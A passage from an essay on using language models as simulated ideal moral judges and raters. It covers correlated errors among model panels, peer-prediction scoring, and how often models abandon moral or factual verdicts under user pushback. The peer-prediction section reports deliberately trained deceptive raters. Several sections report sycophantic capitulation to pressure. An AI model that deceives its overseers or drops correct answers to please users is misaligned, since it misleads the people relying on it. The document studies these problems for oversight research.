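When one specification of an ideal judge disagrees with the others, the developer can't justify dropping it as a bad description of such a judge by pointing to its verdict. Kawall notes that people have this problem too, since two people may each believe that they, and not the other, have reached the ideal standpoint.

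Smith (2025) has since given a different argument in *The Ethics of Agency*. In outline, it starts from the idea of an ideal agent, which is as good as possible at learning about the world and getting what it wants, and whose success doesn't depend on luck. Its success today depends on its not having sabotaged itself yesterday, and on other agents, who could deceive it or refuse to help it develop its abilities. Smith argues that all ideal agents must want everyone to have these abilities, and must want not to interfere with their use, for none of this to be luck. Smith concludes that everyone has a moral reason to help others and a moral reason not to interfere with them.

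An agent may not need others' goodwill to be secure, since a powerful enough agent could protect itself by force. But Smith accepts that even if the argument works, the reasons to help and not to interfere are vague in content and weight, and that people may need social rules to settle some conflicts between them. The deathbed promise looks like one of these conflicts. The reason to help favours the hospital, but it is unclear whether breaking a promise to a dead man interferes with him.

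William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are also pessimistic in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They think it unlikely that most people in future societies would converge on the correct moral view and be motivated to follow it. One of their reasons is that much of today's agreement concerns things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health and wealth. People who have plenty of both may want to do very different things with them. Their conclusion is only partly relevant to ideal judges, who don't need to act on their verdicts, but this reason suggests that agreement on everyday cases may not extend to unfamiliar ones.

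### Whether one judge can hold every perspective

Both sides so far assume that a fully informed judge is possible. Sobel (in an earlier paper, 1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) questioned this. They were criticizing the view that what is good for someone is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood, intellectually and in imagination, the different lives open to her (Norlin 1995, reviewing Rosati's paper). Firth's observer has an even harder task, because it must imagine the lives of everyone involved.

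One of Sobel's examples is an Amish person who doesn't know what other ways of life society offers. A judge who wanted to know what that life is like could live one life after another and remember them all. But it could then never experience the Amish life as someone who knows no other. Alternatively, the judge could forget everything before starting each new life. It would then experience every life properly, but it might judge the same life differently at different times and would still need a way to combine these judgments. Rosati similarly worries that understanding a life from the inside can require a particular character and particular concerns, and that no single person can have all of them at once.

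There are some good replies to Sobel's argument. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, points out that the argument depends on the judge never making a mistake. A fallible judge can also make do with incomplete information. Gwern also describes Anton Tupa's reply that a judge could know all the relevant facts about a life without living it.

These replies may defend the idea of a useful judge, but they don't guarantee that two such judges would agree. In the deathbed case, a judge has to compare the friend's trust with the fear of a patient on the waiting list. If nobody can fully feel both at once, the judge needs some method of weighing them, and two equally well-informed judges might use different methods.

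### Choosing how to idealize

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explores this problem for people who want to define their values as what an ideal version of themselves would want. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, which prefers a world full of intricate machines and flickering light to a world of happy puppies. It can't explain why in terms he could understand. It may have seen something wonderful that he can't see, or it may just have become a different creature with different tastes. If his real values are whatever the right idealization would produce, he can't use them to check the result without first knowing which idealization is right.

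A person choosing between processes for idealising himself could pick the one he currently favours, but his present views about how to improve himself might be mistaken. He could pick the one his ideal self would favour, but this is circular, because he would already need to know which self is ideal. Looking for a process whose result approves of the process doesn't help much, because successful brainwashing would also pass that test, since its victims may be glad that it happened.

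Carlsmith also doubts that a single process would always lead to the same result. Reading the same books in a different order might leave a person with different values. And if facts alone don't determine what people should care about, knowing every fact won't resolve a conflict between two things they care about. A specification can therefore be clear and still describe many possible judges who disagree.

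Carlsmith can still be fairly confident that devoting his life to eating bricks would be a mistake, because he expects that hardly any plausible version of himself would do it. Ideal judges might likewise agree to rule out some options without agreeing on which of the others is best.

### Three judges at the deathbed

We can only guess what the three judges would say about the promise, but going through their reasoning shows where they are likely to disagree.

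Adam Smith's impartial spectator would probably tell the man to give the savings to the nephew. Smith thought that when someone is killed, we feel resentment on the dead person's behalf, even though the dead feel nothing. In the same way, the spectator would resent a broken promise on the friend's behalf. The spectator would also feel for the patients, so the verdict isn't certain, but it would at least take the friend into account.

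The verdict of the person who reflects for years depends on the beliefs they start with. If they are most confident that acts should be judged by their results, they may decide, as Smart did, that their discomfort about breaking the promise comes from a useful habit that gives the wrong answer in this case. Someone more confident that a promise binds even when nobody is watching may instead reject any theory that denies it, as Ross did. Either starting point can lead to a stable and coherent view, so this specification alone could produce either verdict.

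The panel's answer depends on what the developer asks it to decide. Suppose the panel has to choose a general rule. Smart's defence of the gift relies on secrecy, but a panel can't keep a rule secret from its own members. If they all knew that people may break deathbed promises whenever the money would do more good elsewhere, none of them could rely on such a promise when they were dying. The panel would therefore have a strong reason to require people to keep these promises. But if it has to judge only this one gift, and its members are sure that nobody else will ever find out, this reason disappears and the case for giving the money to the hospital is much stronger.

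Even when the spectator and the panel agree, their reasons differ, so a small change could make them disagree. Suppose the panel considers a rule that promises to dying people must be kept, except that money left to someone already rich may be redirected if that would save lives. The panel might accept this rule because dying people would know about the exception and could plan around it. But a dying friend who had never heard of the rule would still have trusted the promise, and the spectator might still resent the betrayal.

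All three judges would, however, condemn the man if he kept the money for himself, and Smart and Ross would too. The developer's choice among the three specifications therefore doesn't affect the verdict on this narrower question.

### How different should the specifications be?

If a developer writes two specifications of the impartial spectator, one calling it "fair" and the other "even-handed", they will almost always produce the same verdict, but this shows only that the two words mean much the same thing. The developer could instead compare a judge who looks only at results with one who also recognizes duties to the dead. Agreement between these two on a case would be impressive. But if they disagree, neither description of a good judge need be faulty, because philosophers still dispute which judge is better. A developer can therefore make agreement likely or unlikely by choosing how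 much the specifications differ, and a high rate of agreement means little unless we know how that choice was made.

A developer could also produce agreement by building moral conclusions into the specifications. If every judge must "respect all promises, including those made to the dead", they will all side with the nephew. Sobel makes the same point about rationality. We could guarantee that all rational people agree by calling people rational only when they reach the approved conclusions, but we would learn nothing about those conclusions from their agreement.

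It seems more useful to start with one specification and change one disputed quality at a time. Firth wanted a dispassionate judge and Rankin a passionate one, so the developer could keep everything else fixed and compare the two. If the verdict on the savings changes, the label depends on whether affection for a dead friend counts as a bias. If it doesn't change, people on both sides of that dispute can accept the label. These comparisons show which disputes the verdict depends on, but not whether it is right.

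### What to do when they disagree

An example from David Enoch, quoted in a comment on *Against utilitarianism*, helps separate the two readings of the ideal judge. We replace a watch's battery because we want the watch to show the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch could not be wrong, and we would have no such reason to replace the battery.

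On the evidential reading, an ideal judge's verdict is good evidence of what is right but doesn't make it right. If two ideal judges disagree about the savings and the question has a correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which one, so the developer should become less confident in both and look for further evidence. Agreement would be some evidence that they are right, unless it came from a shared mistake.

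On the constitutive reading, no right answer exists independently of the judges. Their disagreement might mean that at least one specification doesn't describe an ideal judge. If both do, then on Firth's definition the gift is neither right nor wrong. A relativist would say it is right relative to one judge and wrong relative to the other. Either way, more evidence about the case wouldn't help, and labeling the gift simply "wrong" would be inaccurate.

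In Yudkowsky's proposal for coherent extrapolated volition, a system would act on people's idealized wishes only "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere". A small group's clear, strong objection could outweigh a larger group's weak, confused preference, and he wanted it to be easier to block an action than to approve one. This caution makes sense for a superintelligent system that could change the whole world and can leave a decision to people when it isn't sure what they would want.

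An idealized rater could likewise give a label only when all the specifications agree. But one badly chosen specification could then block almost every label, just as one rational criminal would threaten Michael Smith's moral facts. A model trained on the remaining labels would also still face hard cases after training. If the developer leaves out the deathbed promise, the model will have to extrapolate from easier cases, and nobody will have checked whether it does so sensibly.

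I would also be wary of a rater that responds to the disagreement by rating either choice as fine. That is a moral verdict, and both Smart and Ross would reject it. If the rater abstains, it should record that it has no verdict on these two options and which specifications favoured each. It should still label the judgment the specifications share, that the man may not keep the money for himself.

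## Why raters can agree and all be wrong

Suppose all three simulated judges tell the man to give the savings to the nephew. Three separate judges would be unlikely to make the same mistake, but one language model playing all three could easily repeat its mistake in each role.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 when a majority vote is more likely to be right than a single vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states his theorem for questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether the others are. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the number of voters (kept odd to avoid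 ties) and approaches 100%.

For example, take nine independent raters who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if at least five of them are, so we add up the chances that exactly five, six, seven, eight or nine are right:

Σ C(9, j) × 0.7^j × 0.3^(9−j), for j = 5 to 9, ≈ 0.90

So nine mediocre raters make a fairly good panel. But by the same arithmetic, if each of the nine raters does worse than chance, the majority does worse still. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time, and adding more raters lowers that figure. On a hard moral question, a developer doesn't know whether their raters do better or worse than chance.

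Now suppose the nine raters have a shared error, a mistake they all make because of a common cause. On a fifth of the questions, something in their training misleads all nine. On the rest, each is still right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong on every question in the first group and right on about 90% of those in the second, so it is right about 72% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.90).

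| Number of raters | Majority right, independent raters | Majority right, with the shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 56% |
| 3 | 78% | 63% |
| 9 | 90% | 72% |
| 25 | 98% | 79% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | just under 80% |

Adding raters can't raise the majority's accuracy above 80%, because they all make the same mistake on the same fifth of the questions. Part of the fall from 90% to 72% comes from each rater now being less accurate overall. If each rater did well enough on the other questions to still be right 70% of the time overall, the majority vote of nine raters would be right almost exactly 80% of the time, and adding more raters would barely help.

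The effect on unanimous verdicts is worse. Nine independent raters of this quality would all be wrong on about one question in 50,000. With the shared error, they are unanimous on about 23% of questions, and 86% of those verdicts are wrong. Even if each rater were right on 95% of the questions the shared error doesn't affect, 28% of the unanimous verdicts would be wrong.

Voters who never influence each other can still err together because they saw the same evidence or learned the same concepts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that as a jury with shared evidence grows, its accuracy approaches only the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. Nine raters who read the same description of the deathbed case have the same problem, even if they never confer and were built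 by nine different companies. If the description leaves out a letter in which the friend released the man from his promise, all nine may go wrong.

Within a set of cases where everything the raters share is the same, their remaining errors should be independent. But the theorem's conclusion that larger panels do better still fails in some of these sets, because the shared material is misleading. Each rater is then right less than half the time, so a larger panel is more likely to be wrong.

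### How many votes a panel is worth

A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish converts a panel of overlapping raters into an equivalent number of independent ones. Let ρ be the average correlation between two raters' errors. It is 0 if one rater's errors tell us nothing about the other's, and 1 if both err on exactly the same questions. Averaging k independent scores divides their variance, a measure of random scatter, by k. If every pair has correlation ρ, averaging only reduces the variance to (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k of what it was. We would get the same reduction from this many independent raters:

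effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With nine raters and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of raters is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation even a thousand raters count as fewer than two independent ones. In the example with the shared error, the correlation is about 0.32 and the nine raters count as about 2.5.

The effective number measures how much the raters' errors overlap, not how accurate the panel is. A panel of nine identical raters counts as one vote whether that vote is usually right or usually wrong.

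### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers can measure shared errors directly when they have an answer key. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, against about 13%.

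Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models, so we should expect more overlap than random picking would produce. But Kim and colleagues also found that models shared more wrong answers when they came from the same company or used the same architecture. More accurate models overlapped more too, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. A developer who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

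Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They calculated how much more often two models agree than we would expect from their accuracies alone. They sorted 130 models into five groups by ability and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind a developer would use as raters.

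Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' written answers. Each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A judge that shares a model's misconception will mark the resulting mistake as correct.

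The most direct evidence about panels comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time. In a simulation that allowed for some pairs being harder than others, the majority of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates was right about 94% of the time. The best single model scored 71.8%, so adding the other eight raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

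Agreement still predicted accuracy. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one dissented. A developer could therefore use disagreement to find cases that need more attention. But the models were wrong on 9.1% of unanimous items, far more than the rate of about 0.02% expected from independent judges.

Kohli tried several remedies. Rewording the prompt for all nine models or adding randomness to their answers made almost no difference. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46, perhaps because they reasoned in similar ways. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, with one exception. That method was unstable, doing better on one dataset but worse than a simple majority vote on another. The best single model would have done at least as well as the panel, but identifying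 it requires an answer key.

Some of the apparent errors may have been correct, since the majority of 100 people can be wrong about an ambiguous sentence. But the nine models also counted as only about two votes on RewardBench, where they chose the better of two replies and the correct choices were fixed in advance. It is less clear whether these results carry over to moral judgment, because all three studies used models that are now old and none measured moral errors, which nobody can count without an answer key. In the Reddit study from the first section, different models didn't agree much about who was at fault, so similar training doesn't make models agree about everything, but it is a reason to be careful when they do agree.

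### Several judges in one model

Raters built from different models have at least somewhat different training, but raters made by giving one model three different specifications share all of it. A specification changes the text the model reads, but it doesn't add a moral tradition missing from the training data or correct a false belief about how hospitals spend donations.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labeling for online shops, used a panel of 21 judge configurations and found that the average correlation between their errors was 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families. Together, the 21 counted as only about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel still outperformed each of its members. Adding a new prompt helped little compared with adding a new model family. If the errors of our three simulated judges had a correlation of 0.53,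 they would count as about 1.5 votes, and adding more specifications with the same correlation could never bring the total to two.

This can only be a rough guide, because telling a model to judge first as Adam Smith's spectator and then as a panel of equals changes the task far more than rewording a prompt about products does. Kohli allows that giving models different personas might change how their errors correlate. But a model might also reach its usual verdict whatever the persona, then justify it in that persona's style.

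A developer can test for this by asking the model to judge the deathbed case as Smart would. Smart published his answer, which gives the developer an answer key for what Smart thought, though not for what is right. If the simulated Smart sides with the nephew, the model isn't following its instructions, and its agreement with the other simulated judges means very little.

Letting the raters discuss the case is unlikely to make their agreement more trustworthy. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) describes groups of language models that discussed factual claims, and some models confidently agreed on false ones. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. But discussion gives raters a new way to influence each other, so a developer who wants to count their verdicts separately should collect them before any discussion.

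### Where an impartial manner comes from

A model's verdicts often sound impartial, but this doesn't show that the simulation has worked. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) considers whether a language model might have a "view from everywhere". The philosopher John Rawls asked people to choose the principles of their society without knowing who they would be in it. People find this difficult because they can't forget who they are. A language model has learned from the writing of rich and poor, employers and workers, and belongs to none of these groups, so it might come closer to what Rawls wanted.

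Neuman doesn't assume that this is true, and gives four possible explanations for output that seems impartial:

- The model may really reason as Rawls hoped, ignoring who people are while protecting their basic liberties and the worst off.
- It may produce a statistical compromise among the opinions in its training text.
- It may repeat the outlook of the educated, mostly English-speaking institutions that wrote much of that text.
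- Its later training may have rewarded it for talking about fairness, inclusion and safety.

The last three could easily make several raters agree without making them right. Companies train their models on overlapping text and reward similar manners, so two models might both defend the promise because honouring a dying wish sounds respectable. Even the statistical compromise would poorly represent humanity's views, because some people write far more than others and training gives some documents more influence.

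Neuman proposes experiments to tell these explanations apart. Researchers could tell a model that it is rich, then that it is poor, and then that it doesn't know which it will be, and see how its choices change. They could describe invented peoples, such as the Orins and the Belans, giving each a stated income and level of health, so that the model can't rely on existing opinions about familiar groups. They could also make a historically dominant group the worst off, to see whether the model helps that group.

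Another experiment would compare a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the same model after its later training. If the impartial manner appears only in the finished model, the fourth explanation becomes more likely. Neuman presents these experiments as a research programme and reports no results from them. Developers would mainly use them to check whether two raters agree for a shared reason unrelated to the merits of the case.

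### What agreement can tell us about accuracy

With some extra assumptions, we can put limits on raters' accuracy using only how often they agree. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, wanted to know whether a model could be more accurate than the people who labeled its test questions. They derived an upper limit on the people's accuracy and a lower limit on the model's.

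The upper limit on raters' accuracy assumes that when one rater is right, another is at least as likely as usual to be right. Suppose two raters are each right a proportion p of the time. Both are then right at least p² of the time, and they agree whenever both are right, so p² can't be larger than their rate of agreement. If they agree on 81% of questions, neither can be right more than 90% of the time. The assumption lowers the limit only slightly here. At least one rater is wrong whenever they disagree, so even without the assumption their average accuracy can't exceed 90.5%.

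The lower limit is more useful to a developer, because it could show that a rater is good. Suppose we compare a new rater with a reference, such as the majority view of a group of people, and assume that when the reference is wrong, the new rater is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the mistake. The new rater is then right exactly as often as it agrees with the reference when the reference is right, and at least as often as it agrees when the reference is wrong. Its overall accuracy is therefore at least as high as its rate of agreement, so a rater that agrees with the reference 85% of the time is right at least 85% of the time.

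A model is more accurate than the average person if the lower limit on its accuracy is above the upper limit on theirs. Xu and colleagues first tried this comparison on two tasks with known answers, naming the most common colour and the most common shape in a picture, with 100 pictures per task. Their assumptions held on both. They then applied it to judgments about how pairs of sentences relate. The average person could be right at most 90.4% of the time, while one model agreed with the people's combined labels 91.9% of the time, so under the assumptions the model was more accurate than the average person.

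Shared errors invalidate the lower limit. If the two raters from the earlier example are both misled on a fifth of the questions, they agree on about 66% of all questions. The method would then put each rater's accuracy at 66% or higher, but each is right only 56% of the time. The assumption fails because when one rater is wrong, the other usually makes the same mistake. The upper limit, about 81%, still holds but doesn't help much.

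Xu and colleagues advise users of their method to check its assumptions on a small set of questions with known answers. For a moral rater, the closest equivalent would be cases that nobody seriously disputes, such as torturing someone for fun. But raters could correct each other's mistakes about these cases and still share a mistake about promises to the dead.

### Scoring raters by how well they predict each other

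Peer prediction is another way to learn from several raters without an answer key. Economists developed it to get honest reports from people when nobody can check the reports. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models.

Their slides explain the idea with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is four, though the obvious one is three, the ratio of the radii. Someone who knows this can guess that other people will say three, but people who say three are unlikely to expect anyone to say four. Someone who can't solve the puzzle could therefore identify the better solver by asking people to predict each other's answers.

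In the full method, the raters only answer the question, and a separate model makes the predictions. Qiu and colleagues call this model the expert, although it can be much weaker than the raters. The expert estimates the probability of rater B's answer before and after it sees rater A's answer. Rater A's score is

log P(B's answer | A's answer) − log P(B's answer)

added up over all the other raters. An honest, informative answer should help the expert predict what others will say, so it should score well.

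The main theorem assumes that all the raters and experts share a prior, meaning they start with the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. Honest answering is then an equilibrium, so nobody gains by lying while the others are honest, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior unrealistic and prove an approximate version of the theorem for large, varied groups whose beliefs don't differ too much. Other versions of peer prediction have weaker guarantees. According to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), honesty is only one of many equilibria in the original 2005 method, and some uninformative equilibria can give rewards that are just as high.

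The method can work well even when the expert is much smaller than the model. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores and recovered most of the lost accuracy, using an expert about one-sixtieth the model's size.

Results were worse when many raters were deceptive. In one test with four raters, deceptive answers scored worse than honest ones if one rater was deceptive, but better if two or three were. With a smaller expert, honest answers often scored higher even when most raters were deceptive. The correlation between peer prediction scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics but only 0.02 in the humanities, which are probably closer to moral questions.

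Shared error is a more basic problem, because raters can be honest and mistaken. Suppose raters A and B both condemn any act described in disrespectful language, whether or not the act is wrong. The expert thinks there is a 50% chance that B will condemn an act, then raises this to 90% after learning that A condemned it. If B does condemn it, A earns log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. A would earn the same if both raters were responding to real wrongness. A rater that wasn't misled by the language would usually score lower, unless its answer explained the mistake well enough for the expert to predict that B would make it.

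The circle puzzle also works because people who understand it can see why others get it wrong. That may not be true in ethics. Ross would defend the promise and Smart would break it, but each could predict the other's view, so their predictions don't show which of them is right. Being good at predicting moral reactions also doesn't make someone a good judge. A political strategist may know what will outrage voters without having any special insight into what is wrong.

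### Making agreement informative

Agreement between raters is stronger evidence when they are unlikely to make the same mistakes. If the errors of Kohli's nine judges had a correlation of 0.20 instead of 0.39, the judges would count as 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2. Choosing models from different companies isn't enough to reduce shared errors. The three most similar pairs in that study each combined models from different families, and keeping only the best model from each family lowered the count to 1.93 votes. Goel and colleagues found signs that changing a model's architecture may not help much either.

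Using different training data seems more promising, at least for mistakes that come from the data. A developer could compare models trained mostly on different languages and moral traditions, or models whose later training came from groups with different ideas of good behaviour. The developer would need to measure the effect, because text from different places can contain the same prejudice. Neuman points out that deciding which traditions to add and how much weight to give them is itself a moral choice.

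The raters could also use different methods. One might judge each case directly while another applies principles that a person has written down. People could be raters too. Kohli estimated that small panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the panel of models, although this estimate treats the people as interchangeable. Different people could also write separate descriptions of each case, so that one omission doesn't mislead every rater.

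Before using raters on moral questions, a developer can measure how strongly their errors correlate on questions with known answers. A high correlation would be a clear warning, but a low one would be only mildly reassuring, since models that make different mistakes about chemistry might still make the same mistakes about promises.

As with differently specified judges, agreement is stronger evidence when the raters have opposite leanings. If a rater that usually favours whatever does the most good also sides with the nephew, a shared leaning towards promises can't explain the agreement.

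## Stability under counterargument

A developer can also give the rater the best case against its verdict and see whether the verdict changes. This test needs only one rater, and a verdict that the rater keeps after hearing good objections seems to deserve more trust than one that nobody has challenged.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that because fallible people can't compare their opinions with the truth directly, their best ground for confidence is having invited everyone to refute those opinions. He thought Newton's physics deserved people's full confidence only because they had been free to question it. He also said we should hear objections from people who believe them and will argue for them as hard as they can. Einstein later showed that Newton's physics was only approximately right, so a theory can survive two centuries of open criticism and still be wrong.

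In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), the philosopher Crispin Wright called a claim superassertible if someone could have grounds for it that would survive any amount of scrutiny and new information. He thought that in some subjects, perhaps including morality, truth might be no more than this. That view resembles the constitutive reading. If it is right, challenging the rater tests part of what makes a verdict correct, but only a small part, because no developer could try every argument. On the evidential reading, survival is only evidence of correctness, and a false verdict might survive every challenge.

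### Running the challenge

The test has five steps:

1. Ask the rater for its verdict and its reasons.
2. Have a person or another model write the strongest case for the opposite verdict, answering those reasons.
3. Show the rater this case and ask again.
4. In a separate conversation, exchange the sides, so that the rater starts from the opposite verdict and reads the best case against that one.
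5. Repeat this for many questions and count the changes in each direction separately.

Suppose the rater says the man should give the savings to the nephew, because he gave his word and his friend relied on it. The opposing case is Smart's defence of the secret gift. In the fourth step, the developer writes the hospital verdict into the conversation as the rater's earlier answer, then argues Ross's side.

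If the rater ends up favouring the nephew in both conversations, its final verdict doesn't depend on its starting one. If it always sides with whoever spoke last, the label depends on the speaking order. If it keeps whichever verdict it started with, the arguments made no difference.

Models also change their answers by chance, so the developer needs to measure how often this happens without a challenge. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) does this by replaying each conversation with only the challenge removed. If the rater changes its verdict in 12% of conversations with the challenge and 5% without it, the challenge accounts for the difference of seven percentage points.

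### Why a low rate of change is not enough

An early experiment, *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024), had one model try to persuade another in 100 ambiguous moral scenarios and measured the share of decisions that changed. A low share could come from sound judgment or from a tendency to keep the first answer regardless of the argument.

Two raters can change their verdicts equally often when challenged and end up with different accuracy. For example, each might be right in 80 of 100 cases and change 10 verdicts. If one corrects 10 mistakes, it ends up right in 90 cases, and if the other abandons 10 correct verdicts, it ends up right in 70. A developer wants selective updating, which means changing a verdict for good reasons and keeping it against bad ones.

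Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, measured this on factual questions, where there is an answer key. They recorded how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one, and how often it accepted a correct suggestion after getting the question wrong. These are five of their ten models:

| Model | Gives up a correct answer | Accepts a correction |
|---|---|---|
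| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.9% | 31.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6% | 99.8% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 35.8% |

GPT-4o mini gave up the fewest correct answers, so it would rank first on a test that measured only that. But it also rejected most corrections. SmolLM3 accepted every suggestion, good or bad. Gemma 3 was more likely to follow a bad suggestion than a good one.

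Making a model better at keeping its correct answers under disagreement often makes it less likely to accept valid corrections. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) told 23 models that several other models all disagreed with their answer. On a broad knowledge test, the best previously published method for resisting a wrong group raised the share of correct answers that models kept by 7.9 percentage points, but lowered the share of corrections they accepted from a group that was right by 15.3 points. Asking models to reason first improved both rates, but only in subjects where they could reliably work out the answer. On hard science questions and obscure facts, it improved one rate and worsened the other.

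Training can have the same drawback. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep correct answers when users pushed back. On one set of fact-checking questions, the rate at which it gave in fell by 32.9 points, but the rate at which it corrected its mistakes when shown real evidence also fell, by about 50 points. Training for both resistance to pushback and responsiveness to evidence reduced the problem but did not always remove it.

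The Google DeepMind study of moral argument found a similar result for moral advice. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also tried adding four worked examples to the prompt instead of training the model. The share of quarrels in which the model sided with both parties fell by about two-fifths, to 26.8%, but it accepted the user's description of the problem in 29.0% of posts, more than five times as often as before.

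### Pressure in both directions

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, June 2026) tested nine models on 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones from the ETHICS benchmark, each with two possible answers. Kim and Flanigan put a note above each question saying that experts, or most respondents, favoured one answer, which was either the benchmark's answer or the other one. Two kinds of note, three strengths, two directions and three styles of prompt made 36 versions of each question, and the models gave 972,000 responses in total.

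The beneficial compliance rate is how often a model that was wrong at first switched to the benchmark's answer when the note favoured it. The harmful compliance rate is how often a model that was right at first switched away when the note favoured the other answer. Kim and Flanigan divide the first rate by the second and call the result compliance asymmetry. A ratio above 1 means that a model follows helpful notes more readily than misleading ones. With the strongest notes and an ordinary prompt, the averages were:

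| | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before any note | 69.1% | 50.3% |
| Beneficial compliance | 40.2% | 36.8% |
| Harmful compliance | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| Average of the models' ratios | 1.58 | 1.04 |

On factual questions, GPT-4o followed helpful notes more than three times as often as misleading ones. On moral questions, it followed both nearly equally often, at 15.3% and 13.1%. Models that knew more facts were more selective on factual questions but not on moral ones. Asking the models to reason briefly before answering raised both moral rates to about 51%, and telling them to judge independently lowered both to about 17%. Neither instruction significantly changed the ratio between the two rates.

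Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell helpful moral pressure from harmful moral pressure. I don't think their data can show this. The notes contained no arguments, so even an excellent judge would have had nothing to weigh. A model could favour the helpful notes only if it already had some information about the right answer, for example if its confidence was lower when it was wrong.

The accuracy figure is a more serious problem. All nine models scored between 47.9% and 53.4% on the moral questions, where guessing would give 50%. If the answer key is unrelated to a model's answers, its "right" and "wrong" verdicts are two random samples of the same verdicts. The notes oppose the model's verdict in both samples, so it should change its verdict about equally often in each, and the ratio should be close to 1 however good its judgment is.

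Kim and Flanigan repeated their analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models had agreed. Their counts imply that the models' answers matched the key only 51% of the time on these moral questions, compared with 78% on the factual ones. The key may be faulty, or the models may have shared a habit unrelated to the questions, such as preferring the first option. In either case, we can learn little about moral judgment from a ratio near 1.

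These models gave up more than a third of their moral verdicts because of an unexplained claim that other people disagreed. This finding doesn't depend on the answer key. However, the strongest model tested was GPT-4o, which is now old.

### Current models

Some newer models are much less likely to change their verdicts when a user disagrees. In October 2026, Huang and Zhang reported on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 240 short moral stories. After the model gave its verdict, the user replied with a single line, such as "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was wrong". GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict in 2 of 24,000 replays, and the replies had little effect on Claude Opus 5. But the line quoted above raised the share of verdicts that Claude Sonnet 5 changed by 25.5 percentage points. In one story, someone pours water on an open wound to clean it. Sonnet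 5 called this acceptable all 21 times it was asked without pressure, but called it wrong when the user added that line.

The wording of the challenge also mattered. The rate at which GPT-5 mini changed its verdict rose by 38.1 points when the user stated the opposite verdict, but by only 4.7 points when the user said "I don't think your answer is right". For Claude Haiku 4.5, saying "I don't think your answer is right" had the larger effect. Across the models, the effect of one kind of challenge was almost unrelated to the effect of the other. A developer who tests only one kind could therefore choose the wrong rater.

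Answers were least stable on hard cases. For ten of the models, the effect of the confident line was about 40 points larger on stories where a model's answers were already divided than on stories where it always gave the same answer. A rater that seems steady on average might still change its answer under pressure on a hard case like the deathbed promise.

Since the user's lines gave no reasons, a good judge should ignore them, and GPT-6 Astra almost always did. But a rater that ignored every argument would get the same score. Huang and Zhang could separate these possibilities on arithmetic problems by checking the answers and looking for written calculations. When challenged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often worked through the problem again and corrected itself. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing new work, and when the user stated the opposite answer, it abandoned correct answers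 more often than wrong ones. How a judge would check its work on the deathbed promise is less clear.

### Challenges that include arguments

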